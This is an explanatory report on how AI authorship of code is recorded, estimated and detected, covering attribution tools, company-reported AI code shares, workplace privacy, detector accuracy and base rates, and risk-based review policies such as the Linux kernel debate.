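If a supported agent inserts a line and the developer commits it unchanged, the record is correct. But if the developer pastes the line from a chatbot in a web browser, no agent reports writing it, so Git AI marks it as human, and Cursor's count would presumably put it under "non-AI". Agent Trace's "unknown" would be more accurate. "Human" in these records means only that no connected tool reported writing the line, which is much weaker than evidence that a person wrote it. An editor could log that 40 lines were pasted at once, but developers also paste their own code from other files.

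The line may also come from a tool that the recorder doesn't support. Git AI lists 12 agents that run on the developer's computer and four that run elsewhere, and users can add others. A model that runs entirely on the developer's machine sends nothing to a vendor, so there is no server log to check either. If someone uses a personal subscription at work, that use doesn't appear on the employer's dashboard.

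Next, an automatic formatter may split the line in two:

```
if not lines:
    return DEFAULTS
```

Git now shows the formatting commit as the last one to change this code. A program following Agent Trace's lookup steps opens that commit's record, if there is one, and finds no agent listed. The hash no longer matches because the text has changed. Anthropic's matching tolerates different indentation, but it may not recognise the split line, depending on matching strategies that the documentation doesn't describe.

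Merging can also break the connection between the record and the code. If the project squashes the commits and nothing moves the notes, the record stays with commits that are no longer part of the main history. Slow review can leave AI-written lines unattributed in Claude Code's metrics, because a session from five weeks before the merge falls outside the 21-day window.

Finally, the developer may read the model's answer and retype it. A tool that marks lines on insertion records these lines as typed by a person. Matching the text afterwards could instead credit Claude, for example if Claude Code had put a line in the same file a week earlier and the developer had deleted it and typed it again. The same method could also credit Claude with a common line that a person wrote independently.

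When reformatting, squashing commits, slow reviews or outdated plug-ins cause authorship records to be lost, the loss is usually accidental, and better software can prevent many of these losses. Pasting and retyping are harder to interpret because developers do both routinely but can also use them to hide AI use. A developer who wants to hide it can also choose an unmonitored tool, turn off telemetry or remove the record before sharing the code.

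Some projects try to make tampering detectable. agentdiff, another open-source recorder, signs each record with a cryptographic key, and Birkholz and Heldt (2026) have drafted a format for verifiable records of agent sessions. A signature lets a reviewer check that a record hasn't changed since it was signed. It cannot show that every AI-written line has a record, so a developer can hide AI use without forging anything by never creating one.

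### What companies say about their own code

Some large AI developers publish figures for how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most precisely defined recent figure. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a figure that is reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* and Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a rough estimate on stage at a Meta developer event in 2025. OpenAI's figure, reported in Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026), measures the share of employees who use the agents rather than the share of code AI writes.

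| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | How much people edited those lines; how large the gaps in attribution are |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | Whether the unit is lines or changes; how edited and autocompleted code counts |
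| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in its repositories "written by software" | Whether older, non-AI code generators count; how anyone measured it |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 98% | Employees who use Codex agents | What share of the code the agents write |

OpenAI's 98% doesn't measure the share of code, since an employee who asks Codex for one small script a week could count as much as one who delegates everything. Microsoft's estimate is more than a year older than Anthropic's figure, which matters because the shares have risen quickly. Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder. Part of such a rise could come from a change in what the company counts, such as starting to include agents' edits.

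Anthropic's own figures differ. In January 2026, its *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across teams. That month, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as putting the company's share at "pretty much 100%". TechSpot reported that the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has said "90%-plus".

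A footnote in *When AI builds itself* explains much of the difference between the 80% and 90% estimates of Claude's share of code. The higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower one covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic also counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude, although no person typed them. Suppose Claude wrote 80 of 100 merged lines, a conventional generator produced 10 and people typed 10. Claude's share is 80% of all the lines but 89% of the lines written by either Claude or a person.

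A company-wide average can also mislead when AI use varies between teams. In October 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examined chief executive Dario Amodei's claim that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, Amodei said this was true of "many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% and that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines across the company.

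Companies also exclude different things from the total. Qoder, another AI coding tool, filters out abnormally large commits, which are often imported libraries, and commits that only merge other work. Excluding a 50,000-line imported library can raise the AI share sharply without any change in how people work. Comparing Google's 75% with Anthropic's 80% would require knowing what each company excludes, how it treats edited lines and what unit it counts.

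Even a perfect count of AI-written lines would not show who made the decisions. Anthropic's economic researchers used a classifier to attribute the decisions in sessions with Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. A developer may therefore have designed a change even if Claude wrote every line of it.

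### Controlled tools and agent accounts

Tool records work best in an organisation that controls the developers' computers, the approved AI tools and the server that receives the code. Such an organisation can install a recorder such as Git AI on every machine, keep plug-ins up to date, block unapproved chatbots on its network and set the server to refuse any commit without a record. Some companies control even more. OpenAI (2026) describes building Pando, its own system for storing code and its history, because ordinary Git servers could not keep up with the volume of work.

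Such a company can also give each agent its own account. Whoever makes a Git commit can set the author's name to anything, but the server can log which account sent it. If an agent uses the developer's login, both the name and the log point to the developer. If the agent has its own login, the company can identify its changes without relying on a trailer, require a person to approve them, and keep the agent out of sensitive systems. The company can also revoke the agent's access without locking out the developer. Dependabot, the update program that Kubernetes accepts, already submits changes under its own account.

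Separate accounts suit agents that run on a server and open their own pull requests. An agent on a developer's laptop often uses the developer's access rights unless the company sets it up differently. An account also identifies only who submitted a change, so an agent's code looks like a person's once that person copies it into a new pull request. Kubernetes' signature check encourages this copying. A company could compare new changes with logs of its agents' output, but few volunteer projects have such logs.

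With all these controls in place, the main way AI-written code can still go unrecorded is for an employee to consult a model on a private device and retype the answer. Few employees will bother unless they have something to gain, so the records should be good enough for statistics and for sending most AI-written changes to the right reviewer. Their accuracy is hard to estimate because neither Git AI's nor Anthropic's documentation gives an error rate. Where AI writes most of the code, knowing that it wrote a particular change no longer narrows down what to check. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, whoever wrote it.

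An open project that accepts code from strangers has almost none of this control. It cannot install anything on contributors' computers or limit which models they use. It could require an Agent Trace record with every pull request, but the record is a plain text file, and a contributor can enter "human" as the contributor type for code that AI wrote. Anthropic could in principle sign a statement that Claude wrote certain lines, but no company can certify that no other model wrote the rest.

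Public data therefore give a minimum for agent use. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on GitHub, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests for its December report and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8%. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the 225.8 million commits and pull requests it could attribute to an agent. Part of that lead comes from Claude Code marking its work by default, and the units differ between agents. Amplifying also notes that its count for Claude can miss squashed commits. An agent that leaves no mark by default would look rare in these data even if many people used it.

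### Whether logging is workplace surveillance

A record of where each line came from also shows how each employee works. Claude Code's dashboard ranks the ten users who contribute most, and administrators can export the figures for everyone. Cursor's report attaches the developer's email address to each commit. A link to the full session reveals more about the developer, because prompts can show false starts, gaps in knowledge and questions they would not ask a manager. Anthropic suggests using the leaderboard to find people who can teach their colleagues, but a manager can just as easily use the full export to find those who use the tool least.

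One reply is that the software can collect less data. Git AI's makers promise "no filewatchers or keyloggers". The tool works offline and keeps the text of sessions out of the repository. It still stores links to those sessions, and the employer may choose to keep the sessions on a company server.

Companies can also limit who sees the recorded data. Worklytics, which has a commercial interest because it sells workplace analytics, points out that Claude Code's dashboards show no prompts. Reading conversations requires a separate compliance interface, and only an organisation's primary owner can create the keys for it. Qoder lets ordinary members see only their own figures, while administrators can see the whole organisation's and, in some versions, individual members'. These limits protect developers' data from colleagues more than from their employer.

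Copilot users can turn off telemetry in their editor if their employer permits it. This gives them control over the data, but it also removes their lines from the count of AI-written code, so a company that relies on that count for oversight has good reason to keep them from turning it off.

Anthropic says it does not reward its staff for the number of lines they write. This policy restricts how managers use authorship data but not its collection, so employees have to trust that the policy will last. That is harder where an employer sets targets for AI use.

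An authorship-based rule needs much less data than these systems can collect. To decide whether a change gets a second reviewer, a company has to know whether AI wrote any of it, or perhaps how many lines. It does not need the prompts, the cost per employee or a ranking, and it could delete the sessions after a few weeks if it accepted that faults would be harder to trace. But it can't make the remaining record anonymous, because the commit names the developer, and anyone who can read both can calculate how much of that person's code AI wrote. Developers who fear how their employer will use the figure can paste from a private chatbot or retype its answers, and the log will record their AI-written code as human.

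## Recognising AI-written code from the code itself, and how often detectors are wrong

A contributor can leave out a label, and a developer can retype a chatbot's answer so that no tool records it. But the code still reaches the project, so an accurate detector would let the project enforce a ban or a disclosure rule even against people who lie.

Detectors use four main methods. Three look for unintended traces in the code: unusual predictability, patterns that a neural network has learned from examples, and measurable habits of style. The fourth looks for a watermark that the model's operator has added.

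### How predictable the code is

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. At each step the model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and it usually picks one near the top. If the same model later processes code it wrote, it should therefore rank most of the tokens in that code near the top again. Code written by people tends to contain more tokens that the model ranks low.

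Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Between Lines of Code*, compared 10,000 Python functions from open-source projects with versions that the model CodeLlama wrote from the same function definitions and comments. CodeLlama's code was more predictable in every respect, but the difference was largest in the spaces and line breaks. The model laid out its code regularly, while people varied. The researchers used this difference in a detector called DetectCodeGPT, which works in four steps:

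1. For each token, it looks up the rank that a language model gives that token (1 for the most likely). It takes the logarithm of each rank and averages the results.
2. It makes 50 copies of the code. In each copy it inserts extra spaces at half of the possible places, or extra line breaks after half of the lines, choosing the positions at random.
3. It calculates the average log rank of each copy and compares the copies with the original.
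4. It flags the code as AI-written if the score exceeds a threshold.

```
score = mean log rank of the altered copies / log rank of the original
```

In one comparison, the average log rank was 0.32 for CodeLlama's code and 0.81 for people's. If the insertions raised both figures by 0.3, the score, which is the new figure divided by the original, would be 0.62 / 0.32 = 1.9 for the model's code and 1.11 / 0.81 = 1.4 for the person's. A threshold of 1.6 would then separate them.

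Shi and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI sample a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. DetectCodeGPT averaged 0.83 across six models, against 0.77 for the log rank alone. On one collection of CodeLlama's code, its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.67 when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random. The model that calculates the score does not have to be the one that wrote the code. When StarCoder calculated it, for example, the AUC was 0.93 on StarCoder's own code and 0.87 on CodeLlama's. But all six models were small and dated from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method detects code from the agents that developers use now.

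### Trained classifiers and style features

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and AI code from labelled examples. A neural network turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts these into one score for "AI" and one for "human". A standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

```
P(AI) = e^(AI score) / (e^(AI score) + e^(human score))
```

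Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and 2.3 if it was 10%.

Training a classifier this way requires code known to be written by a person or by a model. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, took most of their human examples from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. They had one model describe each human-written function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Both versions do the same job, so the classifier can't tell them apart just by the kind of task.

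Some other collections pair AI code with much older human code. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, took human files from 2008 to 2010 and had 11 models write code for 165 tasks the researchers designed. A classifier could do well on that collection partly by recognising old code, which would not help with a change submitted today. The age of the examples seems to matter. In *Agent or Human?*, a detector's AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84 when the researchers trained it against human commits from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones.

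With style features, people decide what the program measures. They might choose the length of names, the share of lines that are comments, the number of blank lines or how much the indentation varies. Shi and colleagues found that CodeLlama's code had more error handling and a smaller share of names than people's, and more comments at the higher temperature. A simple detector multiplies each measurement by a weight, which it learns from labelled examples, and adds up the results:

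```
score = b + w1 × comment share + w2 × name length + w3 × blank lines + ...
P(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))
```

A variant counts the words and symbols in the code and gives more weight to those that few other samples contain. Both kinds of detector need little computing power, and a reviewer can see which measurements caused a flag. A developer who knows the measurements can change them, for example by deleting comments.

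### Watermarks and the test that finds them

A model's operator can mark code while the model writes it. In one common scheme, the operator uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into a green half and a red half before each choice, with a new division each time. The model then favours green tokens slightly. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens. In text without the watermark about half should be green, so the test measures how far the count exceeds half of the n tokens:

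```
z = (green tokens − n/2) / √(n/4)
```

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30 / 7.07 = 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count this high less than once in 50,000 trials. The operator can therefore calculate the false positive rate (the share of human-written code that the test would wrongly flag) before using the test. For the other methods, researchers have to measure that rate on samples, which may not resemble the code a project receives.

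The test is much weaker on short changes. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 65%, but chance would produce at least that many 13% of the time. Code also has many places where only one token makes sense, so the model can't favour green there. Suppose 160 of the 200 tokens are like this, and 80 of them happen to be green. If the model picks green for 36 of the other 40, the total is 116 and z is only 2.3. More than 1% of unmarked code would score at least that high.

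A developer who renames variables or rewrites lines removes part of the watermark. Wang and colleagues point out that watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and that it cannot cover code that already exists. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. A strong watermark would therefore be good evidence that a model wrote the code, but the lack of one would be almost no evidence that a person did.

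### Why code is harder than prose

Code gives a writer fewer choices than prose does because a programming language's syntax is fixed. After `for i in range` in Python, the next token is almost always an opening bracket, whoever is writing. The writer's choices are mostly in names, comments, layout and overall structure, and many projects have conventions for those too.

Formatters remove much of the remaining difference between human and AI code. Many projects use them to set the spaces, indentation and line breaks in every change automatically. Shi and colleagues found the clearest difference between people and models in these features, and after formatting, a person's code is as regular as a model's. Even without a formatter, DetectCodeGPT and the strongest rival methods misclassified one of the study's human-written examples because its author had spaced it neatly.

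Code changes also tend to be short. In *Agent or Human?*, the median commit by a person changed 21 lines, compared with 26 for GitHub Copilot's agent and 60 for Claude Code. The changed lines may be scattered over several files, and some are deletions. Most detector tests instead use complete functions or files, which give the detector more code to analyse.

Detectors designed for prose work poorly on code. Wang and colleagues tested seven of them on code, and each either missed much of the AI-written code or wrongly flagged much of the human-written code as AI-written. They then built a detector that combines several of them.

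### What happens on unfamiliar code

*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of code detectors. It contains about 2 million samples in nine programming languages, written by people and by 77 models from 11 families. Detectors train on one part of the collection and are tested on another in three tasks. They must tell human from AI code, name the family of the model that wrote a sample, and sort samples into human, AI, mixed and disguised. Mixed code is a person's code that a model completed or rewrote. Disguised code comes from models that the researchers instructed or trained to write like people.

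The F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of AI-written samples that the detector catches). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low, and a perfect detector scores 1. AICD Bench uses macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each category.

In the human-or-AI task, the detectors were trained only on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++. The test also included other languages, such as Go and PHP, and two other domains, research code and general-purpose software. The table shows averages over all the detectors.

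| Task | Code in the test | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human or AI | Familiar language and domain | 0.63 |
| Human or AI | Unfamiliar language | 0.42 |
| Human or AI | Unfamiliar domain | 0.20 |
| Human or AI | Unfamiliar language and domain | 0.21 |
| Which model family | Familiar models | 0.15 |
| Which model family | New models from the same families | 0.05 |
| Human, AI, mixed or disguised | Familiar sources | 0.37 |
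| Human, AI, mixed or disguised | Unfamiliar sources | 0.12 |

Weak detectors lower these averages, but the best ones also did poorly. On the full human-or-AI test, the best of the trained detectors, which counts words, scored 0.43, below the 0.46 expected from random guessing. Six of the nine simpler detectors scored exactly 0.18, the score for calling every sample AI-written, so their errors were human code labelled as AI. At least one detector caught each AI sample, but there were some human samples that every detector wrongly flagged. The researchers read those human samples and found no consistent machine-like traits, only differences from the human code in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.62, judging a 5% sample without any special training.

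The detector that best identified the model family scored 0.33. It recognised 81% of the samples from OpenAI's models but only 7% of those from DeepSeek's, and it misclassified 48% of the StarCoder family's code as human-written. A company that allows only one vendor's model could not use it to find code from another vendor's.

The same detector, ModernBERT, was also the best at the four-way task, with a score of 0.62. It classified the samples as follows:

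| Actual origin | Called human | Called AI | Called mixed | Called disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Mixed | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Disguised | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

The detector rarely missed AI involvement of any kind, but it wrongly flagged 23.3% of the human-written samples. It also classified most of the mixed code as fully AI-written. A rule with a threshold, such as ToS;DR's 20%, depends on telling mixed code from fully AI-written code. The test does not cover the opposite mixture, in which a person edits a model's code, which is how many developers work with agents.

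### Disguised code and false positives

AICD Bench extends an earlier collection by some of the same researchers. Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Droid*, gathered over a million code samples from people and 43 models and used them to train a detector, DroidDetect. They also reported how often each detector recognised human code, so the false positive rate can be calculated.

| Detector | Human code wrongly flagged | Disguised AI code caught |
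|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT (predictability) | 16% | 48% |
| GPTSniffer | 35% | 49% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 47% | 10% |
| M4 | 60% | 73% |
| CoDet-M4 | 62% | 63% |
| CoDet-M4, retrained on Droid's data | 4% | 51% |
| DroidDetect, large version | 2% | 92% |

DroidDetect's 2% is the best figure here, but the detector had trained on samples from the same collection it was tested on, including code with the same kinds of disguise. After training only on general-purpose code, its smaller version scored 99% on that kind of code and 54% on programming puzzles. The 92% therefore shows that a detector can learn to recognise disguised code after training on examples of the same disguise, and a developer who uses a new one is more likely to avoid detection.

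SemEval-2026 Task 13, a public contest, gave dozens of teams a chance to improve on these results. ACL's call for participation, *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, lists academic integrity, hiring tests and software security as reasons for it. The training data for the contest's human-or-AI task was almost all Python. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) counts about 457,000 Python samples among 500,000. The test again added new languages and domains.

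Detectors entered in the SemEval-2026 contest scored almost perfectly on familiar code and worse on unfamiliar code. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) scored 0.993 in validation and 0.845 on the test. The one in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) fell from 0.99 to 0.35. It still caught 88% of the AI samples, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI-written. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) describes a system that placed sixth of 81 teams with a score of 0.737. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes systems for all three of the contest's tasks, including one with mixed and disguised code. They were competitive on each task but well behind the best.

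Accuracy alone can mislead. When Chauhan and Nur first trained a classifier to identify the model family in the contest, it reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.086. Since 88.4% of the samples were human-written, a program that labelled every sample human would have been just as accurate.

### Tests on real changes

The collections above contain isolated samples, and the newest models in AICD Bench date from 2025. Two studies from the second half of 2026 used real changes by coding agents. In both, most of the useful evidence came from what the agent wrote about the change, and the code added little.

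*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied 33,580 pull requests by five agents and 6,618 that the dataset labelled as human. With the agents' names, links and standard phrases removed, the classifier separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of human and AI pull requests. The titles and descriptions alone gave 0.85.

An earlier paper, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), used the same agent pull requests and reached 97.2%, but only at telling the five agents apart. It suggests that maintainers could use the method to enforce AI policies. However, a classifier that can only choose among the five agents would assign a person's pull request to one of them, so it can't determine whether an agent was involved.

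*Agent or Human?* tests detectors under the conditions closest to those a project would face. Its commits come from 1,226 established GitHub projects and run to August 2026, and the agents include Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor. The researchers removed the agents' signatures and tested each detector on projects it had not been trained on. They also kept the real proportion of agent commits, which was 5.9% in the test.

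The best detector counted words in both the commit message and the code. It reached an AUC of 0.86 and caught 50% of the agent commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were by agents. Out of every 1,000 commits, 59 were by agents. The detector caught about 29 of these and wrongly flagged about 59 human commits, a false positive rate of about 6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 labelled examples, caught 79% of the agent commits in a smaller sample, but its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 30% of the human ones.

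Some of the flags counted as errors may have been correct. The researchers counted a commit as human if it had no recognised mark of AI use, so if someone had deleted the mark from an AI-written commit, the detector would be marked wrong for flagging it. The true precision could be higher than 33%, but nobody can say by how much without knowing which of those commits AI wrote.

Claude Code's commit messages had a median of 73 words in a typical project, against 10 for people, and message length was the most useful clue. When the detector was given only the code, its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.72, and most of its remaining ability to identify AI commits came from the size of the change. Among commits of similar size from the same project, month and programming language, the AUC from code alone was 0.53 for Claude Code and 0.55 for Copilot, barely better than guessing. A developer can evade a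 detector that relies on long messages by writing a short one, and a person who explains their changes thoroughly is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Detectors also go out of date. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-counting detector caught 2.4% of its commits and one based on style and size caught 0.5%. In another test, the AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of its commits carried a standard template. Human commits changed too, with longer messages and more changed lines per file than before coding agents existed. A project would need to retrain its detector regularly on new examples of known authorship, which it can get only from contributors or tools that disclose AI use.

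### What a flag is worth

Even a detector that works much better than these can produce mostly wrong accusations if the base rate, the share of all changes that are AI-written, is low. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 changes at three base rates.

| | 10% AI-written | 50% AI-written | 90% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
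| AI-written, flagged | 80 | 400 | 720 |
| Human, wrongly flagged | 45 | 25 | 5 |
| AI-written, missed | 20 | 100 | 180 |
| Human, not flagged | 855 | 475 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 94% | 99% |
| Share of unflagged changes that are AI-written | 2% | 17% | 65% |

If b is the base rate, t the share of AI-written changes that the detector catches and f the false positive rate, the last two rows come from these formulas:

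```
share of flags that are right = b×t / (b×t + (1−b)×f)
AI share of unflagged changes = b×(1−t) / (b×(1−t) + (1−b)×(1−f))
```

If 10% of changes are AI-written, a flag is wrong 36% of the time, and 45 of every 1,000 changes lead a maintainer to suspect someone who did nothing wrong. If 90% are AI-written, a flag is almost always right, but the maintainer learns little from it. Assuming that every change is AI-written would be correct for 900 of every 1,000 changes, while the detector is correct for 815. About two-thirds of the unflagged changes are also AI-written, so the maintainer can't assume that a person wrote them.

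This is a particular problem for bans, because when most contributors comply, the base rate falls and each flag becomes weaker evidence that a change was AI-written. At a base rate of 2%, the same detector would flag 16 AI-written changes and 49 human ones, so about three-quarters of the accusations would be false.

The same calculation applies to the results on balanced samples. If Ghaleb's classifier, which scored 0.89, made both kinds of error equally often, it would flag 89% of agent pull requests and 11% of human ones. In a project where agents wrote 10% of pull requests, 47% of the pull requests it flagged would be written by agents.

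A project could flag only the changes that a detector scores highest, though it would then miss more AI-written ones. This helps if human changes rarely score that high, but in *Agent or Human?*, 68% of the commits in one detector's top-scoring 1% were labelled human. Adding a second detector may not help much, because every detector misclassified some of the same human samples in AICD Bench.

Regular contributors are more likely to get at least one false flag because their code is checked more often. If each human-written change has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, someone who submits 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A detector may repeatedly flag a person whose normal style resembles a model's, and a maintainer could mistake the repetition for stronger evidence of AI use.

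A flag can still help a maintainer decide which changes to read first, as *Agent or Human?* recommends. If the flag is wrong, the maintainer does some extra reading and nobody is accused. A flag would not justify rejecting a change under a ban, and Rust's instruction that style is not evidence is consistent with these results.

### Estimating a total

Wrong flags matter less to someone who only wants to know how much code AI writes overall. If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can correct the total. Let d be the share of changes that the detector flags. Then the estimated base rate is:

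```
b = (d − f) / (t − f)
```

Suppose the detector from the example flags 125 of 1,000 changes. The estimated share of AI-written changes is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, which is correct even though 45 of the flags are wrong and the detector missed 20 AI-written changes. But the formula doesn't show which 45 flags are wrong. Any contributor whose change was flagged can truthfully point out that more than a third of the flags are mistakes, and the maintainer can't use the corrected total to show that this particular flag is right.

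Daniotti and colleagues used this formula to estimate AI's share of Python code on GitHub. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on test functions of known origin. They applied it to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024, including only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, then corrected the totals using the error rates from the test. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the functions from contributors in the United States, 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. The version published in Science, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), gives the American share as 29%.

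The correction works only if the error rates are right for the code being checked. Suppose the example detector's false positive rate on real code is 10% instead of 5%. If it flags 12.5% of changes, the correct estimate is 3.6%, not 10%. The mistake matters much less when AI writes most of the code. If the detector flags 72.5% of changes, the estimate falls only from 90% to 89%.

Daniotti and colleagues could partly check their false positive rate on real code, because people must have written any functions that predate the first AI coding tools. Their estimate of the AI-written share for 2020 is about 0%. There is no similar check on how much AI code the classifier catches. It was trained on the output of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and it may have missed more code from other models, in which case the estimates are too low. Differences between groups need more caution than the overall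 rise. They estimated that newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced users for 28%, but part of that gap could come from false positives if beginners' own code looks more like a model's.

More recent counts mostly rely on traces such as agent accounts, commit trailers and configuration files, which researchers can verify more easily than a classifier's output. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), two people checked each item in random samples of about 400 flagged commits, files and pull requests. Someone reviewing a function flagged by a classifier usually has no such trace to check.

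Counting traces gives only a minimum, however, and that minimum depends heavily on which traces researchers look for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several kinds of trace. A search for bot accounts alone would have found 3.3% of them. The 5.9% agent share in *Agent or Human?* is also a minimum. It is compatible with the 29% that Daniotti and colleagues estimated, because they counted Python functions that any AI tool may have written, while *Agent or Human?* counted only commits in established projects that carried traces of five agents.

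## The case for setting checks by risk and not by author

If a faulty line of code lets strangers into customers' accounts, the harm is the same whether a model or an engineer wrote it. Supporters of risk-based rules conclude that the checks on a change should depend on what it could break, and that the person who submits it should be responsible for it. Under such rules, nobody has to establish whether a model wrote the change, and labels, tool records and detectors can establish that only in part.

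### Torvalds's argument that AI is just another tool

In November 2025, Linux kernel developers were discussing draft guidelines for patches made with AI. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and has the final say on what enters it, argued that the rules should not "treat AI as anything special at all" (Torvalds 2025, in the mailing-list thread *Provide guidelines for tool-generated content*). Kernel developers had long changed many files at once with tools such as sed, which replaces text, and Coccinelle, which rewrites code that matches a pattern. They name the tool in the commit message and often include the script. Torvalds wanted contributors to disclose AI use in the same way, as one more detail of how a patch came about, with the prompt in place of the script.

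Mike Rapoport objected to the comparison, pointing out that AI can generate code from scratch "en masse". Torvalds called this a change in degree, and Anvin (2025) replied that it mattered for copyright. Torvalds also noted that the kernel already contained several million lines of AMD graphics code that a program must have generated, and that the project had asked only for the usual sign-off. That precedent only partly answers the objection, because AMD's program presumably worked from descriptions of AMD's own hardware, whereas a language model was trained on other people's code.

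In January 2026 Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, asked for wording about low-quality AI patches. Torvalds (2026) replied that this was pointless because the people who send such patches won't label them: "The documentation is for good actors". Stoakes (2026) answered that he had never expected a document to stop them. He wanted to avoid headlines saying that the kernel accepts AI patches, which he feared would bring an influx, and he wanted a text to cite when he rejected one. Neither purpose depends on bad contributors being honest, so Torvalds's objection doesn't affect them.

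Torvalds became firmer during 2026. In a July message quoted by Willison (2026), he told developers who object to AI that they could start their own version of Linux or walk away. In October, as the kernel's maintainers prepared to drop their label for AI-assisted patches, he mocked the idea of forbidding AI for particular tasks. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that he told Laurent Pinchart, who wanted to keep some form of disclosure, to give up compilers too and write in assembler. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, while a programmer using assembler writes those instructions by hand. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), he believes developers must understand their code, whatever they used to write it.

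The compiler comparison is limited because a model's code can depart from the request without warning, so someone has to read it. Programmers seldom need to read a good compiler's output, because it reliably preserves the meaning of the program. Torvalds had conceded in 2025 that AI makes the result "potentially much more subtle". His answer is to require contributors to understand the code, which works only if maintainers can tell whether they do.

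### A policy that forbids disclosure

AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026) is a ready-made policy that a project can copy into its repository. It lets contributors use any tool on their own computers but forbids them to add notes about AI to their submissions. A project may automatically close a submission that contains such a note. Contributors must test the change, be able to explain the code line by line, and reproduce the problem they want to fix. They must also write their descriptions and replies to reviewers in their own words.

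The policy forbids disclosure notes on the grounds that disclosure cannot make a bad contribution acceptable. That agrees with the case for risk-based rules, but much of the policy still depends on authorship. It bans contributions from bots and agents, requires contributors to affirm "You wrote it yourself", and lets maintainers close anything they believe is AI generated. It states that "Suspicion is enough" and that maintainers owe no explanation. A developer who had an agent write ten lines and understands all of them cannot disclose this or truthfully make the affirmation. Since style is poor evidence of authorship, maintainers will also sometimes close the work of people who used no AI, and the policy includes an apology for this in advance.

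### How a project checks by risk

A risk-based rule needs a way to recognise a risky change before it does damage. One of the simplest is a list of sensitive files and the people responsible for them. On GitHub, a project can keep this list in a file called CODEOWNERS:

```
/help/         @writers
/login/        @security-team
/migrations/   @database-team
```

When a pull request changes anything under `/login/`, GitHub requests a review from the security team, and the project can block the change until a team member approves it. A project can also require two approvals for such files, so that nobody, including an attacker who has stolen one developer's account, can change them alone. Companies apply the same idea to whole systems when they rank them by how much damage a failure would do, as Amazon did with its tiers.

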